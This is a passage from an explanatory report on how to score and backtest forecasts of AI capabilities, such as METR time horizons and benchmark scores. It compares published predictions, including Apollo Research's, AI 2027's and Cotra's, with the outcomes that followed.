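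The table scores three forecasts for Opus 4.6, all with a median of 7.2 hours, and treats the measured 12 hours as exact.

| σ | 95% range | Interval score | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.9 to 8.8 hours | 13.0 | 11.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.37 | 3.5 to 15 hours | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1.50 | 23 minutes to 136 hours | 5.9 | 1.4 | 0.42 |

The middle forecast scores best on every measure. The narrow and wide forecasts have almost equally bad CRPS, but the narrow one has a far worse log loss.

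The log loss also becomes infinite if a real system reaches a milestone that none of 10,000 runs reached, because the simulation gave that event a probability of zero. Reserving some weight for possibilities outside the model, as suggested earlier, prevents this. The modeller should choose the score before the outcome is known and average it over many outcomes, since a narrow forecast can score best on any single outcome by luck.

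### Apollo Research's backtest

Backtesting lets a modeller check forecasts against many known outcomes without waiting for new results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) backtests six ways of forecasting benchmark scores.

Each of the six methods predicts a model's benchmark score from its release date or its training compute. Two predict the score directly with an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that to a score with an S-curve. The measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates the models.

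Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models' scores on six benchmarks, mostly question-and-answer tests. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the frontier models, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

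| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The route from release date through PC-1 performed best in the backtest. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up, through Elo, because nearly every frontier model has a public Elo rating. The gap between the two routes is small, and the team warns that the errors are noisy because so few models were on the frontier. The backtest also scores only point forecasts, so it cannot show whether the method's ranges have the right width.

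The forecasts were for agentic benchmarks, a different kind of test from those in the backtest. Apollo Research's summary of the work (2025) gives the forecasts for January 2026, including SWE-bench Verified scores of 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result by then |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best harnesses | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic) |
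| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), best harnesses | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5, 32 of 39 tasks) |
| RE-Bench, simple harness | 0.73 | Above 1 |

The last two results come from Cotra's notes. The method's forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. It was also too low on RE-Bench, where a strong human solution scores 1, although the best results there probably came from better harnesses than the forecast assumed. Some team members had thought the forecasts too conservative because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, and two of the three results support them.

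SWE-bench Verified may not have been a fair target for the 87% forecast. OpenAI's audit implies that about 16% of the benchmark's problems had tests that reject correct solutions, so a system that had not seen the answers would have struggled to score above about 84%.

Apollo Research also gave ranges for dates. Its median forecast for a RE-Bench score of 1 was around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Systems reached that score about a year before the median date. This was inside the range, but the range spans nearly eight years, so the result is only a weak test of the forecast.

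### Forecasts that have met outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and practised forecasters to predict the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May, and at a doubling time of 131 days, the remaining 10% growth would take about 17 days. The institute also recorded a forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The score reached 33%, which is three times the forecast odds of success. Because both forecasts are single numbers, these misses show the direction of the error but not whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

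Forecasts have also been too high. In December 2024 Cotra predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Planned Obsolescence reports that she was too high on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her prediction. She was far too low on AI companies' revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from her baseline. She had multiplied the survey's figure of $4.5 billion for 2024, but a friend who looked into it put the true figure nearer $6.4 billion. The same multiple would then have given about $24 billion.

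*AI 2027* is harder to score because it gives a single path with no range around it. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, compared its pace with actual progress and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and later at closer to 75%. An event the scenario places two years after publication would come after about three years and one month if the pace stayed at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%.

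How closely a scenario matches later results depends on the metric used to check it. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, started by tdo (2025), one commenter noted that the best SWE-bench score was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out and that the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was 75%, so it rose about half as much as predicted. Another commenter read the scenario's superexponential line as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of about 42 minutes. The forecast started at 15 minutes, so the horizon had doubled about one and a half times instead of the predicted four.

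On research speed, by contrast, thezvi argues that METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. On real work, however, Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times longer than those in company data, where AI systems complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He acknowledges that the scenario used METR's kind of task length, so his comparison tests the forecast and the gap between benchmark tasks and real work together.

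Two other checks found progress faster than the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a line to the frontier models released before February 2025 and compares it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. A forecast with that line as its median would have needed a σ of at least 0.65 for its 95% range to reach the median later model. If the outcomes were independent, all eight would land above a median forecast with a probability of 1 in 256, but they share one trend, so they mostly reflect a single change of pace. The cutoff was also chosen with hindsight, at the arrival of coding agents.

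*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a narrower ability, how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the team's tasks are nearly saturated and it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

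### When the yardstick runs out

Some forecasts will never have a reliable later result to be checked against. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its 228-task suite, so nobody can use that suite to check the worked simulation's median of 253 hours for November 2027.

A result reported only as a minimum can still be scored. The log loss for "at least 16 hours" is minus the logarithm of the share of runs above 16 hours. In the worked simulation, about 10% of runs are above that level in April 2026, so the log loss is 2.3. With METR's growth rate since 2024, the share is about 36% and the loss is 1.0. A simulation with a median of 1,000 hours would have nearly all its runs above 16 hours and a log loss near zero, the best possible. This score penalises only forecasts that are too low, so a modeller who used it to choose between simulations would tend to pick the one with the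 highest forecasts.

Switching to the 80% horizon can restore a fair test. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, and the suite has plenty of tasks around that length, so simulated ranges for the 80% horizon can be checked for longer than ranges for the 50% horizon. However, the same fitted curve gives both horizons, so a shortage of long tasks affects both to some extent.

Cotra's predictions for the end of 2026 show both problems. She made them when Opus 4.5 led METR's chart at 4 hours 49 minutes and Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's capability index at 154.

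| Measure | Median for the end of 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours (20th percentile 15, 80th about 40) | At least 16 hours on the old suite, about 40 on the new one |
| Epoch's index | 169 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

The outcome could be anywhere above the 20th percentile of Cotra's distribution on the old suite, and it is at about the 80th percentile on the new one if the third-hand figure is right. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and decided not to think too hard about how they would change the measure. Her two percentiles imply a σ of 0.58, which is wide enough to cover a modest change of suite.

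The index is easier to judge because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, so a value of 169 should mean 19 points above GPT-5 in any edition. With almost four months of the year left, the index's best score had risen 13 of the predicted 15 points. At about 15 points a year, it would end the year near 172.

### When the suite changes

Every published forecast should state the benchmark suite, the version of the curve, the date of the data, and what will count as the outcome if the suite is retired. Once the outcome is known, the modeller should score the forecast as first published before revising the inputs, because revising them first would hide the error that the check is meant to find.

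If METR revises a suite, models measured on both versions can be used to convert results between them. In the January 2026 revision, the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by an average factor of 1.3, with a scatter of about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. To score a forecast made on the old suite against a result from the new one, a modeller can divide the result by 1.3 and combine the 0.17 with the other errors by adding squares, as above. The factor holds only near the frontier, since the oldest models' horizons fell in the same revision.

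Replacing a benchmark suite needs more care than revising it, because the new tasks may test something else. Newsroom America reports that one of the judgment tasks in METR's November update required models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The modeller should score a forecast about checkable software tasks only on tasks of that kind. If too few models have been tested on both suites to link their scores, the modeller should close the old forecast as unresolved and make a new one.

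New results can then change the weights in a mixture, such as the earlier one of METR's three growth rates. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability density that its growth rate gave to the new result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. For Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the calculation gives these weights:

| Growth rate measured since | Before | After, treating 12 hours as exact | After, allowing for METR's error |
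|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25% | 14% | 22% |
| 2023 | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 2024 | 25% | 41% | 28% |

One release ten weeks after the starting date should barely change the scenario weights. A modeller who ignores measurement noise would shift much of the weight to the fastest trend because of a single model. Refitting the growth rates with Opus 4.6 included and then also changing the weights would count the same result twice.

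A newer trend estimate is more informative. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update, or a growth rate of 2.3 a year. That is near the top of the 1.57 to 2.36 range that METR's January figures gave for the trend since 2023. If the underlying data confirm it, a modeller should raise the centre of the scenario distribution and stop using the January range.

It also helps to write down in advance what would count against a scenario. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably convincing, and wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.
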